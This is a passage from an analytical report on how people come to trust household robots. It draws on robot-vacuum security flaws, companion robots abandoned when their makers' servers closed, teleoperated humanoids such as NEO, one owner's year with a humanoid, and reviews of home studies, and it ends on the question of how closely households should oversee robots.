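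The company agreed to pay Azdoufal $30,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Engineer receives $30,000 for exposing a vulnerability affecting 7,000 robot vacuum cleaners*. In September it launched the Romo 2 with an emphasis on privacy, as Campbell (2026) reports in *DJI launches new robot vacuums with an eye toward data privacy*. Other makers have similar problems. James (2026), in *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, describes how someone with one stolen certificate could control other Shark vacuums that used servers in the same region and access their live cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords. A researcher had reported the flaw in March, and Shark still had not fixed it in July.

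### When the servers go off

Owners of companion robots have lost them because the maker ran out of money. Jibo was a tabletop robot with a swivelling head that chatted, danced and recognised faces. Its first buyers paid for it through a crowdfunding campaign in 2014, and it went on general sale in 2017 for $899. The company laid off much of its staff in 2018 and then sold its assets. In March 2019, the robots played a recorded message telling owners that the servers would soon be shut down and that Jibo would then be able to do much less. The message also thanked owners for having the robot around, and the robot danced. Some owners told reporters they were grieving.

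Moxie, a robot made by Embodied and sold for about $800, was meant to help children aged about five to ten practise social and emotional skills. In December 2024 the company told customers that an investment had fallen through and that it was closing. Moxie would stop working because it could not hold a conversation without the company's servers, and most customers would get no refund. Embodied gave parents a letter to help them explain the news to their children, and some parents posted videos of their children crying. Members of Embodied's technical team then developed OpenMoxie, which helped families with the skill to set it up by letting them run a substitute for the servers on a home computer.

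Buyers could have known that both robots needed an internet connection, but they had much less chance of knowing how long their makers could pay for the servers. Anyone who followed the news about Jibo's layoffs did have some warning.

A child's crying shows attachment to the robot, not trust in the company that made it. The parents had more reason to lose trust, in Embodied rather than in Moxie, because they had relied on the company to keep the robot running. Jibo and Moxie owners could not decide for themselves when to stop using their robots, unlike the families who kept a reading robot after their children outgrew its lessons.

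### Worries about a robot people don't own

Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025), in *Is it always watching?*, interviewed 19 American adults about privacy and security in the spring of 2024. All owned a smart home device and had used an AI chatbot, but about half did not know what a social robot was. The researchers described an imaginary one with features from five real robots, and let participants believe a company was making it. They asked how participants would feel about buying it for themselves, a child, an older relative or the whole household, and about using it for education, medicine or therapy. They raised privacy only in the last part of the interview.

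Nearly everyone raised a privacy concern before then, and about half were concerned about video and sound recording. Most had little or no concern about a robot for themselves, but most had at least one about a robot for a child. Only a few worried that a robot could move around and map the home. One of them imagined it going through her purse to look at her credit cards. By the end of May, a stranger had used an Ecovacs robot to chase a dog, which may have made her worry seem less far-fetched than it had in April.

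Participants wanted a light or sound to show when the robot was recording, covers for its sensors, a switch to stop all recording, and a way to review and delete what it had collected. Ecovacs robots had such a warning sound, but an intruder could turn it off. A lens cover would protect them better because it still works when a stranger controls the software, although a robot that steers by camera may not be able to move with the cover on.

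One participant was comfortable with medical uses as long as the robot complied with HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Bell and colleagues point out that HIPAA applies to health providers, insurers and certain others, so it would not protect data collected by a robot that a family bought for itself.

Bell and colleagues also discuss a proposal from earlier research that leaks of personal information mainly reduce trust in a robot's performance, while intrusions into people's feelings and relationships reduce moral trust. The Roomba testers don't fit this well, because they responded to a leak, or the fear of one, by asking whether the company had been honest and who was accountable.

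### Whether owners changed what they did

Owners can easily express a worry in an interview, but there is much less evidence that they act on such worries. Most of it comes from people whose robots were hijacked by a stranger. Swenson stopped using his robot for good. The man in El Paso unplugged his, though he may have plugged it in again later.

The other events show little about whether owners changed how they used their robots. The Roomba testers had to give theirs back, so they no longer had a robot to stop using, and Greg only said he would not buy one. Jibo and Moxie owners lost the service whatever they thought of the company. Most Romo owners had at most a news story to react to. None of the reports gives the number of owners who covered the camera, kept the robot out of the bedroom or sold it.

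Research on other smart home devices suggests that many people would keep using their robots as before. Bell and colleagues cite one study in which immediate benefits outweighed privacy concerns for many consumers, and another in which people worried less if they trusted whoever collected the data. They also cite evidence that people will pay more for better security, which lets them act on a worry without giving up the device.

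Continued use would not show that owners still trusted the maker. One of Bell and colleagues' participants found it "so terrifying" how much technology companies know about her, but accepted it as part of a social contract with them. She might run a robot every day without trusting its maker. Another participant regularly deleted the voice recordings from her smart speaker. An owner who deleted her robot's recordings would also be acting on distrust, but the robot's log of cleaning runs would not change.

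Makers could answer much of this question from data they already have. Suppose a company sells one vacuum with a camera and one without, and leaked images from the camera model make the news. If owners then ran that model less but used the other as much as before, the leak would be the likely cause. But a company has little reason to publish such a comparison.

### What months of good service cannot show

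One participant told Bell and colleagues that she had no concerns about a social robot, and that the idea was so new she wouldn't know where to begin until she had experienced it. Using a robot is a good way to find out whether it spills water or gets stuck under the sofa, but a very poor way to find out about data leaks.

Suppose an owner thinks it equally likely that her robot's maker is careful, with a 1% chance of a serious leak each year, or careless, with a 5% chance. Six months then pass without a leak. This would happen 99.5% of the time with a careful maker and 97.5% of the time with a careless one, so she should raise the chance she gives to a careful maker only from 50% to about 50.5%. Even this small rise assumes that she would hear about every leak, and if she would never hear about one, her estimate should stay at 50%.

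In the same six months, the robot may have cleaned the floor well 200 times. With the illustrative numbers used earlier for Guo and Yang's model, that would raise her trust from 0.50 to 0.99. Those runs are good evidence about its cleaning, but if she thinks of the robot as a single thing that has never let her down, she may become just as confident about its camera and start running it in the bedroom while people are dressing. Her trust would then have what Lee and See call low functional specificity.

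Owners can't learn much about a robot's security or its maker's finances by talking to each other. If 7,000 Romo owners compared notes, they could quickly work out how often the robot gets stuck, because each home is a separate trial. But all 7,000 robots depended on servers with the same flaw, so thousands of good reports were little more evidence of security than one. The same is true of a maker's finances, because a company that closes its servers closes them for everybody.

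She can disconnect the robot from the internet for an hour to see what it could still do if its maker closed, though the test won't show how likely a closure is.

For the other risks, she needs evidence from outside the home. According to Digitpatrox, South Korean government agencies reported in 2025 that hackers could exploit a flaw in a Dreame vacuum to watch through its camera and could steal photos from an Ecovacs and a Narwal, while Samsung and LG models did well. A buyer can learn more about security from such tests than from a year of the vacuum cleaning well, although a software update can make the results out of date. Another of Bell and colleagues' participants said she would want to know how many breaches the manufacturer had had. Buyers would also benefit from knowing how quickly the company fixed them and whether it told its customers.

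Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), a December round-up of robot flaws, says the practical risk to most British households is small and advises them to install updates and keep smart devices on a separate Wi-Fi network. The separation makes it harder for someone who has taken over a vacuum to reach the family's computers, but it does not stop that person from looking through the vacuum's camera.

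## General-purpose robots in homes in 2026

By early December 2026, makers of general-purpose home robots had taken thousands of orders, but few of the robots seem to have reached ordinary homes. No published study has yet followed people's trust in them over months, and the evidence comes from company announcements, news reports and a few first-hand accounts. A person may be operating the robot remotely for some chores, so a household can't always tell whether it has seen the robot's skill or the operator's. This was rarely an issue with robot vacuums.

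### Orders, test homes and hourly visits

The best known of these robots is NEO, a humanoid 5 feet 6 inches tall with a soft body and a knitted suit. The robotics company 1X announced it in October 2025 in *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025). Buyers could pay $20,000 for delivery in 2026 or wait for a subscription at $499 a month. According to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), customers booked 10,000 robots in five days, as many as the company expected to make in the next year.

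A booking requires only a $200 deposit, though, which 1X's *NEO* order page describes as fully refundable. Because customers risk almost nothing by booking, the bookings are better evidence of interest than of trust.

By the end of April 2026, 1X had started full production in Hayward, California. It gave its staff priority for the first robots, to test at home, and told customers that some would get theirs in 2026 and others later. In May, heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reported that the company planned its first deliveries to private customers by the end of the year. On 25 October, the Russian magazine article *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (Компьютерра, 2026) described NEO as already on sale but controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset. None of these sources gives the number of robots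 delivered to customers.

The staff who test NEO at home know what the robot can do, can ask a colleague when it fails, and have a reason to want it to succeed. They can help 1X find faults, but their trust in the robot is a poor guide to how much an ordinary family would come to trust it.

People in San Francisco can hire a humanoid robot from Tau Robotics for $30 an hour to vacuum, clean kitchen counters and take out the rubbish. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reported in August that Tau had announced the service in July as a pilot open to 1,000 households. In September the company said demand was growing and customers were joining a waiting list, according to Euronews' *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (2026). Neither the 1,000 places nor the waiting list shows how many homes a robot has cleaned. The number of customers who booked a second visit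 would be an even better measure of trust, because they had seen the robot work and still accepted the risk of damage to their belongings.

Hiring a robot by the hour is also different from living with one. Each of Tau's robots costs $50,000 to make, so it would have to work nearly 1,700 paid hours to cover that. It will probably have to serve many homes, and a household may get a different robot each time. Any trust that grows over several visits is therefore likely to be in the cleaning service rather than in any one robot.

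In China, GigaAI unveiled the SeeLight S1, a humanoid on wheels, on 20 May. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reported in June that the first 100 had entered household testing. But the demonstration it describes took place in a model flat in Wuhan. One robot fetched bread, heated chicken in a microwave and served breakfast in under eight minutes. Another took clothes out of a dryer, folded them and put them in a wardrobe. Zhu Zheng, a co-founder of GigaAI, said that trials would open to real households between July and September, including homes with children and elderly people. The testing reported in June may therefore have involved practising chores more than living with families.

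The robots had learned these chores quickly, in less than a month of training on site, but they had practised in the same flat where they performed them. Making breakfast in an unfamiliar kitchen would be a harder test.

Shen and Du also report complaints from people who had tried robot housekeeping services, but don't name the robots. Tidying four books could take more than five minutes and folding one garment more than ten, and a robot sometimes spilled water when it reached for a mug. An owner who can safely go out while the robot works may not mind the slowness, but one who doesn't trust it unsupervised would save time by folding the clothes themselves.

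Most humanoid robots still work outside the home. Makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, according to a Counterpoint Research estimate cited in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the growth. In early December, the same site reported in its headlines that Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, would ship in 2027. The Stretch robots in New Hampshire have already spent months in family homes, but a university laboratory runs them.

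### How a remote worker takes over

1X's *NEO* product page describes the robot as autonomous by default. Jang and colleagues write that from the first day it can open the door to guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night. For chores it doesn't know, the owner can book a "1X Expert" to operate it remotely. The Jerusalem Post reported that Bernt Børnich, the chief executive, has admitted that remote operators will do most of the work at first. Both descriptions can be true, because NEO may act on its own for most of the day while remote operators do most of the housework.

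The owner uses a phone app to list the harder chores and choose the hours when operators may take control. During those hours, an operator puts on a virtual-reality headset and connects to the robot, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. The operator sees the home through NEO's cameras and does the chore with its arms and hands. 1X can use data from the session to train the robot's AI, so that a later version may do the chore alone.

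According to Ynetnews' *NEO*, 1X promises to blur the faces of people who don't want to appear on video, and to let owners keep operators out of rooms such as bedrooms and bathrooms. Børnich told reporters that NEO can't pick up anything very heavy, hot or sharp. Owners therefore don't have to decide yet whether to let it carry dangerous things such as a pan of hot oil.

BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that operators take over NEO only on request, so the person who booked the session knows that a stranger may be looking through the cameras. But a child, a guest or a visiting carer may not have seen the schedule, and a robot folding towels looks much the same whether or not an operator is controlling it. By contrast, the older adults who tried a telepresence robot could see their caller on its screen.

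NEO has rings on its ears that show its state, such as battery level and attention, according to 1X. It is unclear from 1X's description whether the rings also show when a person is controlling the robot, which is what a guest would most need to know. The Robot Report argued that 1X should embrace teleoperation and sell NEO as a way for people to do housework from miles away, but added that the company would have to be upfront about when someone was controlling it.

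It is less clear how much an owner can refuse. The Jerusalem Post reported that early buyers will have to agree to let operators see into their homes so that 1X can collect training data. But TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes the company as saying that owners who don't want to help improve NEO "can always opt out." Owners may be able to accept the operators' help but refuse to let 1X train on the recordings, or the terms may have changed. Buyers can check the current terms before paying the remaining $19,800.

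Some people worry about what an operator could do while the owner is out. TechRadar quotes a Reddit user who imagined police with a warrant ordering an operator to search through someone's wallet. According to BGR, defenders of teleoperation reply that people already give up privacy when they let in a cleaner or a plumber. The comparison is fair for a booked session, but unlike a plumber, the robot stays in the house afterwards with its cameras. Strangers have already hijacked robot vacuums, and someone who hijacked NEO could also use its hands.

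### Whose skill the household has seen

A well-folded pile of laundry is evidence of different things depending on who folded it.

| Who controlled the robot | What a good result shows |
|---|---|
| The robot's own AI | This version of the software can do the chore in this home |
| A remote operator | The robot's body is capable of the chore, and so is the operator |
| The AI, with an operator correcting it | It depends on how often the operator stepped in |
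| The owner, with a phone and headset | The robot's body is capable of the chore, and so is the owner |

When an operator uses the robot to do laundry well, this shows that its hands can grip a shirt and its battery lasts long enough, but not that the robot itself would recognise a shirt that shouldn't go in the dryer.

Suppose a family's robot does 20 loads of laundry in its first few months. Operators do 16 of them, all successfully, and the robot does the other four by itself and ruins two. If the family doesn't know who did which, it sees 18 good loads out of 20, a success rate of 90%, although the robot's own rate is 50%. In the illustrative version of Guo and Yang's model used earlier, where each failure counts four times as much as a success, the family's trust would be 0.67. If the family counted only the robot's own loads, its trust would be 0.29.

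Four loads are too few to establish the robot's success rate, but the family would at least know to keep wool jumpers away from the robot when no operator is available.

A complete record of which chores the robot did itself and which an operator did would help, and 1X must already have much of it because it schedules the operators. But the record could still mislead, because owners book operators for the chores the robot can't do. The robot's own jobs would then be mostly easy ones, such as opening doors and turning off lights, which are little evidence of how well it would do the laundry.

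The risk of overtrust is probably greatest just after the robot takes over a chore from the operators. By then the family may have seen months of good laundry, all of it done by operators controlling the robot. They have reasonably stopped checking, and they trust the robot's first solo load as much as the earlier ones. Conversely, a slow or clumsy operator could lead a family to underrate a robot that would do better by itself.

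None of this matters much to a family that only wants clean clothes and always has an operator available. The family can judge the robot and its operators as one service, for which 90% is the right figure. That figure stops being right when the division of work between the operators and the AI changes, for instance because the company cuts the operators' hours or gives the AI more chores.

Demonstrations create the same confusion before anyone buys a robot. InsideEVs quotes a blog post saying that a person wearing a headset in another room controlled NEO through every chore in a 2025 demonstration. In July 2026, 1X showed NEO's new hands screwing in a light bulb and picking grapes. 钟 (2026), in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*, cites reporting by WIRED that engineers had programmed some of the movements in advance or controlled them remotely. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, concluded that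 the impressive hands still needed reliable autonomy before they could handle everyday chores. According to BGR, the Chinese company Unitree also depends on operators and has told customers that most tasks will require teleoperation to train its robots.

### When an update changes the robot

The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* describes part of 1X's strategy as "ship and iterate", which means selling the robot and improving it as feedback comes in. In January 2026, 1X (2026) announced an update that it said would let NEO turn any request into a new ability, even with objects it had never encountered. Zhu similarly says the SeeLight S1 keeps learning as people use it.

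These improvements would also make a robot's track record out of date. An owner who has watched a robot load the dishwasher for three months knows how the old software did it. The new software may be better at most things but worse with wine glasses. 1X describes NEO's AI as a generalist model, so training that improves its laundry could also change how it carries a tray. People don't expect this, because human cleaners don't get worse at dusting when they learn to iron.

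A long good record can hide a bad update. In the earlier example, the owner's trust was still 0.83 after 20 runs in which the robot failed half the time. If she had counted each of its 200 old successes as a tenth of a success, her trust would have fallen to 0.43 after those runs, much closer to the robot's new success rate of 0.5.

But if the update changed nothing that mattered to her, discounting the old record would discard good evidence, and her trust would drop from 0.99 to 0.92 before the robot had made a mistake. How much she should discount the record depends on what the update changed. She can't see that, but the maker can at least test it. A note with each update that listed the affected chores and their success rates before and after would be more useful to her than a promise of new abilities.

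Frequent updates also stop a household from building up a long record with any one version of its robot's software. If a robot does laundry twice a week and gets new software every month, the household sees about nine loads from each version. A version that ruins one load in ten would get through nine without a mistake 39% of the time, so even after two years the household may not know how reliable the current version is.

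Any study of trust in these robots would therefore have to record more than earlier home studies did. For each chore, researchers would need to know who controlled the robot, which software it was running, and whether the household knew these things. Otherwise, they could not tell whether a fall in trust in the fourth month came from a bad update, a new operator, or the family having just found out about the operators.

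### A year with Tova

Emily Kate Genatowski, a historian and doctoral student at the University of Vienna, has shared her Vienna flat with a humanoid robot for "the greater part of this past year", as she says in her TED talk, *My Year Living with a Robot*. The robot is a Unitree G1 EDU-1, about 1.3 metres tall, with a depth camera, microphones and a laser scanner. Beforehand, she wondered how her small dog would react to the robot and how it would cope with a house full of delicate antiques.

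*Convivir durante un año con un robot humanoide implica algunas «cuestiones prácticas»* (Alvy, 2026) reports that Genatowski's robot broke many cups and vases and all of her wine glasses. It can detect obstacles, but it also gestures with its arms. When Genatowski tried to add it to her insurance policy, the insurer thought the call was a prank. The robot travels folded up in a large black wooden crate, and the load weighs about 60 kilograms. When she tried to load it into a taxi before dawn, someone said it looked as if she was hiding a body.

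Other people's reactions varied too. Some friends wanted the robot at their parties, and others didn't want it anywhere near them. One mother encouraged her children to ask what they should study to work with robots. The next day, an elderly man tried to pull off the robot's arm while pretending to give it a firm handshake. At a friend's café, it did simple jobs fairly well.

The robot also doesn't recognise Genatowski, because she avoids storing biometric data. The Recursive's *Who Pays When the Robot Breaks a Window?* concludes that this makes it safe but much less useful than a pet camera. She told the same outlet that if the robot causes damage, she is responsible as its owner, although she didn't write its software. Owners therefore have more reason to be careful about relying on a robot, because even if it never hurts anyone at home, they could have to pay for damage such as a neighbour's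 broken window.

Her account is good evidence that a humanoid that detects obstacles can still break glassware, and that an insurer can be unprepared for the question. One home can't show how often either happens. Her robot also isn't a typical household product, because Unitree sells the EDU version for research and teaching. 1X's robot, which is designed to be soft and light, might break fewer glasses, or it might break more because it does more of the washing-up.

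Genatowski also had unusual reasons to keep the robot. She told the University of Vienna's magazine, in Rudolphina's *Presenting… Emily Genatowski* (2026), that she had turned her life and home into an "immersive experiment" to find out which laws, policies and infrastructure need to change. A broken vase is partly a research finding for her, but another owner might have returned the robot after the second wine glass. According to The Recursive's *What Really Happens When You Live With a Humanoid Robot?*, she has also founded PSL, a company that works on how to divide liability when a robot causes damage. Her company gives her a reason to tell the story about the insurer, though that doesn't make it untrue.

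She did not set out to measure trust, and the published accounts don't describe how hers changed. They also leave out how often she left the robot running alone, and whether she did so less after the glasses broke. In a short talk, a speaker is more likely to describe a suspicious crate than an afternoon when nothing happened, but a few months of uneventful afternoons would reveal more about trust. Even a list of the robot's hours, its breakages and the rooms where she let it move unsupervised would make her year much more useful to researchers.

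### Names chosen by the maker

Tau's robots arrive in black company uniforms and already have names, such as Chelsea and Elon. GigaAI calls the SeeLight S1 "Xiaoguang", and in the model flat the request for breakfast began with that name. When a family names a robot itself, as families did with their Roombas and the Marquises did with Robbie, it usually does so after meeting the robot, and the choice may be a sign of affection, or at least of amusement. Using a name the maker chose in advance shows only that the customer knows what the robot is called.

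Genatowski's robot has a built-in language model that came with the name BenBen, but at home she calls the robot Tova.

A human name and a uniform might still affect trust by leading customers to expect the common sense of a human cleaner. Someone who would never run a robot vacuum unattended on a silk rug might assume that Chelsea knows not to use bleach on it. Nobody has tested this with Tau's customers. An easy test would be to send the same robot to some homes as Chelsea and to others with only a number, then compare what people put away before it arrives.

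Researchers studying attachment to these robots will need a different sign of it from the one they used with vacuums. A customer who asks for Chelsea again may have grown attached, or may just have noticed that the last robot missed some crumbs.

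## What the cases share and where they differ

Of the main studies of robots in people's homes, only the shortest, which lasted two days, recorded trust ratings. The longer ones recorded acceptance, use or attachment, or relied on what owners said. The table lists the studies from longest to shortest.

| Robot | Homes | Length | Measure | Direction of change | Still using it at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
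| Luka reading robot, Toronto area | 20 | 6 months, then interviews 4 years later | Use, attachment | Use fell after the first year, then stayed low | 18 of 19 families kept it; most used it now and then or left it on |
| Unitree G1 humanoid, Vienna | 1 | Most of a year | Owner's own account | Not described | Yes |
| Double 3 telepresence robot, United States | 4 | 7 months | Acceptance | Different for each person | All 4, in paid monthly sessions |
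| Roomba, Atlanta | 30 | 6 months | Acceptance, use | Some ratings rose after the first run; use settled by 2 months | Not reported |
| Roomba, Lausanne | 9 | 6 months | Acceptance, use | Usefulness rose slightly, then fell | 3 regularly, 4 occasionally |
| Karotz rabbit, Netherlands | 70 | Up to 6 months | Acceptance, use | Ratings fell, then rose | Not reported; 7 of 21 interviewees remained |
| Stretch, New Hampshire | 5 | About 6 months each | Carers' burden, independence | Two carers felt less burdened | Not reported |
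| Social robot for children | 321 children | 8 weeks | Logged use | Fell rapidly after 2 weeks | Nearly 30% used it throughout |
| Hobbit, Austria, Sweden and Greece | 18 | 3 weeks | Usability, acceptance | Attachment fell | Loan ended |
| Temi reminder robot, United States | 8 | 4 days | Families' impressions | Too short to tell | Loan ended |
| Life-reflection robot, Winnipeg | 14 | 2 days | Trust in robots' advice, anxiety | Both fell | Loan ended |

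The figures in the last column are hard to compare. Many of the families that Zhao and McEwen interviewed cared about their Luka but didn't use it regularly, whereas one telepresence user kept making calls after she decided the robot wasn't worth buying.

### Whether trust rises or falls

None of these studies traced people's trust in one robot over months, so they can't show whether trust typically rises, falls, or dips and recovers. They provide more evidence about interest. Karaosmanoglu, Rozendaal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 39 studies in *The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare* and found that people often lost interest as they learned what a robot could do. Seven of the studies also found benefits from longer contact, such as people becoming more confident using the robot and more comfortable around it. Both can happen in the same home, because as people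 get used to a robot, they find it less interesting but easier to predict.

Interest is a poor measure of trust. In four of the reviewed studies, unexpected or accidental behaviour helped keep people engaged. Such behaviour may be charming in a robot cat that miaows at an odd moment, but it is unwelcome in a robot that is carrying glasses.

Drop-out probably explains part of the recovery in ratings that de Graaf and colleagues saw for their rabbit robot. Averages can mislead even when few people drop out. In Lausanne, the average opinion of the Roomba fell over six months, although the households that eventually adopted it came to think much better of it. Some of that difference was inevitable because the researchers grouped households by outcome. Still, the average curve describes neither the adopters nor the households that rejected the robot.

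The few direct measures of trust show both declines and increases. Trust in robots' advice fell in Winnipeg, where the robot ignored what people told it. In a laboratory study that Gul and colleagues describe, people's trust in a robot called Baxter rose significantly from start to finish.

Both results can be explained if people start with a guess about what a robot can do and adjust it towards what the robot actually does. Trust then rises if they underrated the robot and falls if they overrated it. With Hobbit, trust may have both risen and fallen within three weeks. By the end, nearly all the users thought calling the robot worked well, but hardly any thought picking things up did, though it had impressed people in demonstrations. A single trust score would have averaged these two opinions.

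Trust is harder to interpret in the later months, when people are used to the robot. People who no longer watch their robot get little new evidence about it, and their trust may stay level for that reason alone. Researchers could check by asking people how often the robot failed last month and comparing their answers with the robot's log.

### What a name shows

Owners who feel close to a robot often look after it, which is the best reason to take names seriously. Sung and colleagues linked Roomba enthusiasts' closeness to their robots to more pleasure in cleaning and to the effort they spent on the machine. Some Luka owners made a similar effort. When one family's robot ran out of battery, their nine-year-old son cried, "He's dead! We killed him!" His mother told Zhao and McEwen that the family had since made sure to keep it charged.

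A well-maintained robot deserves more trust. If Khan is right that owners who are attached to their robot lose less trust after a failure, they will also give it more chances to show that it is reliable.

But people often name a robot before they know how well it works. Most of the names in Atlanta came within two weeks of delivery, and the owner in Lausanne who named a robot Elvis chose the name mostly for fun.

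Affection can also appear quickly in a home where the robot works badly. *Designing Robots for Families* describes a four-day trial in which some members of three families called the wheeled Temi robot a friend or one of the family. In one of those homes, the robot had failed to return to its charger and its battery had run out before anyone noticed.

A name chosen in the first two weeks is very weak evidence of trust, because the owner has hardly any experience to base trust on. It may predict patience with later failures, but the studies so far can't show whether it does. Counting names would also miss some attachment, since one boy compared his robot to a little brother but called it Luka, the name it was sold under.

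Treating a robot as a person or an animal can also cause disappointment. In Karaosmanoglu and colleagues' review, this tendency encouraged use in 27 studies, mostly by helping people bond with the robot. It discouraged use in 14, partly by raising expectations the robot couldn't meet. Eleven studies reported both effects.

An experiment could test whether naming a robot encourages owners to care for it or is only fun. Researchers would ask a random half of new owners to name their robot on delivery, then record each breakdown in both groups and what the owner did about it. If naming encourages care, the owners asked to name their robots should clean and repair them more and go back to using them sooner; otherwise, the two groups should behave alike. To learn about trust as well as patience, the researchers would also need to record how soon each owner let the repaired robot run unwatched.

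The Atlanta researchers came close to this design when they gave decorating kits to 15 of their 30 households, but their study was too small for the purpose. Suppose 60% of ordinary owners start using a repaired robot again within a week, compared with 80% of those asked to name theirs. A study would need about 80 households in each group whose robots had broken down to have a good chance of detecting that difference.

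### How workarounds hide a robot's limits

Suppose a robot vacuum gets stuck on 30% of runs when the floor is as the family usually leaves it, but on only 2% after they have tidied up. A family that always tidies first sees it succeed 98% of the time. Trust based on that record is well calibrated for a tidy floor but much too high for an untidy one. The family may not find this out until a babysitter runs the robot without tidying first.

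Tidying up before the robot runs may be a sign of trust or a substitute for it, and researchers who record only the tidying can't tell which. A person who picks up the wires and goes out is relying on the robot within limits they have set, but one who picks up the wires and then follows the robot around may not trust it even in a prepared room.

Chores that people repeat before each run remind them of what the robot can't do, while a lasting change to the home can make them forget. If someone puts a book under a lamp to stop the robot getting stuck, the family may buy a new lamp two years later and not think of the book. But a lasting change, such as buying a refrigerator with room for a Roomba underneath, is better evidence that people expect to keep using the robot.

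Some changes to the home give a robot extra work instead of making its job easier. Zhao and McEwen mention a family that set up barriers so its Roomba would find things like lost earrings under the furniture. This shows some confidence in the robot, though the family had little to lose by trying.

Researchers also remove difficult situations, often before a study starts, as the Hobbit team did by turning down some homes. Karaosmanoglu and colleagues found that the layout of a home or the objects in it hindered robots in several studies, and sometimes led researchers to exclude people from the start. Success rates from such studies may therefore be higher than a robot would achieve in an ordinary home.

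Even a prepared home changes from day to day. The researchers had mapped the area where each Temi would work and saved the places it needed to visit. In one home, a closed door made the robot overestimate the mess in a playroom, and it told a girl to tidy a room that was already fairly tidy. In another, a boy spent most of his screen time upstairs instead of in the living room, possibly to avoid the robot's reminders, so someone reading its log might have thought he had cut down.

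A researcher could find out whether workarounds have misled an owner by asking them to estimate how often the robot would succeed in the room as it is and after tidying. An owner who gives the same figure for both probably doesn't realise how much the tidying helps.

### Accidents and everyday upkeep

In the home studies, owners more often gave up on a robot because it was too much work, kept breaking down or did nothing they needed than because of a single dramatic failure. Some Atlanta households forgave serious damage, and Genatowski kept a humanoid that had smashed her wine glasses. The Swiss mother whose plant was damaged had other reasons to reject her Roomba. But Swenson gave up his vacuum after a stranger hijacked it. An intrusion may be harder to forgive than a breakage because the owner can't prevent another by moving the furniture.

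Karaosmanoglu and colleagues' review also suggests that ordinary faults matter a great deal. Poor performance, including malfunctions, misheard speech, lost connections and trouble getting around, was a barrier to use in 23 of the 39 studies. A lack of safety or security was a barrier in five. These figures count studies that reported a problem, not people who stopped using a robot because of it. "Poor performance" can also mean one serious breakdown or a small fault every day.

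Involving future users in the design doesn't guarantee good performance. The review found only one robot, Hobbit, that researchers had fully designed with its intended users before testing it in homes. Hobbit's pick-up function seldom worked fully.

The work of helping a robot adds up quickly. The Atlanta households planned to replace weekly vacuuming with daily robot runs. If picking up wires and toys takes five minutes before each run, that is 35 minutes a week. If the weekly vacuuming took half an hour, the household loses time even if the robot never makes a mistake. The household may get cleaner floors in return, or it may run the robot less often. In a usage log, fewer runs would look like declining trust.

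Dramatic failures could still be more damaging each time they happen. In a hypothetical group of 100 households, five have a serious accident, and two of those five stop using the robot. Of the other 95, 19 stop because they are tired of looking after it. Upkeep ends use in far more homes, but a household that has an accident is twice as likely to stop (40% compared with 20%). No home study has been large enough to estimate the real figures.

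Interviews may exaggerate the importance of accidents, because people remember the day a mirror broke better than the week they stopped bothering to fold back the rug. Researchers could correct for this by asking owners to record the minutes they spend preparing, freeing and cleaning the robot. Schneiders, Kjeldskov and colleagues point out in *Domestic Robots and the Dream of Automation* that research on home robots has paid little attention to automation itself, which would include how much work a robot takes over.

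Faults may be more frustrating when nobody notices them at first. Four families in the Temi trial lost time with the robot because it failed to reach its charger and the battery ran out. They disliked having to help it, but the researchers thought the lack of any warning might have bothered them more. The families were more relaxed about mistakes they noticed at once. When the robot gave a boy a screen-time reminder while he was reading a book, he laughed and told it what he was doing, though he might have been less amused by the same mistake in the fourth month.

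### Short trials, borrowed robots and willing families

Many studies that researchers call long-term are short by household standards. *Long-term interactions with social robots* (Matheus, Ramnauth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 120 long-term studies and set the minimum for long-term at more than three sessions across three consecutive days. The four-day Temi trial could meet that standard, although some of the families in it said it was too short to judge the robot's effect. Of the 39 home studies that Karaosmanoglu and colleagues reviewed, only a few lasted more than three months, and most had fewer than 20 participants.

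Most people in these studies had also received or borrowed their robot for free. In five of the reviewed studies, taking part affected how people behaved. Some felt obliged to use the robot, some were careful not to damage it, and some used it more at the start and end of the study. Obligation makes use look higher than it otherwise would. Fear of breaking somebody else's expensive machine could make reliance look lower, because a borrower may watch a robot that an owner would leave alone.

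The Luka families were an exception because they had bought their robots shortly before the study. They had less reason to please the researchers, but they may have been reluctant to get rid of a robot they had paid for.

The families who take part tend to be willing and fairly well off. Those in the Temi trial came from a list of people who had already expressed interest, and most were white and had above-median incomes. All the studies in Karaosmanoglu and colleagues' review took place in high-income countries, except for two in China. People in small, crowded homes, where large mobile robots often work poorly, are probably underrepresented.

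Even willing participants may not think they need a robot. In 11 of the reviewed studies, some people said robots were useful for others, such as older or lonelier people, but not for themselves. Someone who feels this way has little reason to give the robot an important task, and so may never find out whether they can trust it.

Researchers who study trust directly have mostly worked outside the home. Of the 34 articles in *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI*, 19 were experiments, and ten of the 34 did not define trust. Gul and colleagues found many studies of how a robot's reliability affects older adults' trust but few on the effect of its predictability, although months at home would give people plenty of evidence about both. Most of the studies they reviewed paired one person with one robot, whereas in a family, one person may have to live with a robot that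 another has decided to trust.

In their review of home studies, Karaosmanoglu and colleagues mention trust mainly as one of several positive emotional responses, alongside curiosity and enjoyment. A home study could measure trust properly with little extra effort. Once a month, researchers could ask each household member how much they trust the robot with each task, and keep asking those who have stopped using it.

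## How closely a household should watch a general-purpose robot

Following a robot around all day uses up most of the time it was meant to save, but a household that never checks on it may come home to a fire. Oversight means watching, approving, checking and stopping what a robot does so that people keep control of it. How much oversight makes sense depends on the task, and a short formula covers most of the factors that matter.

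### A rule for one task

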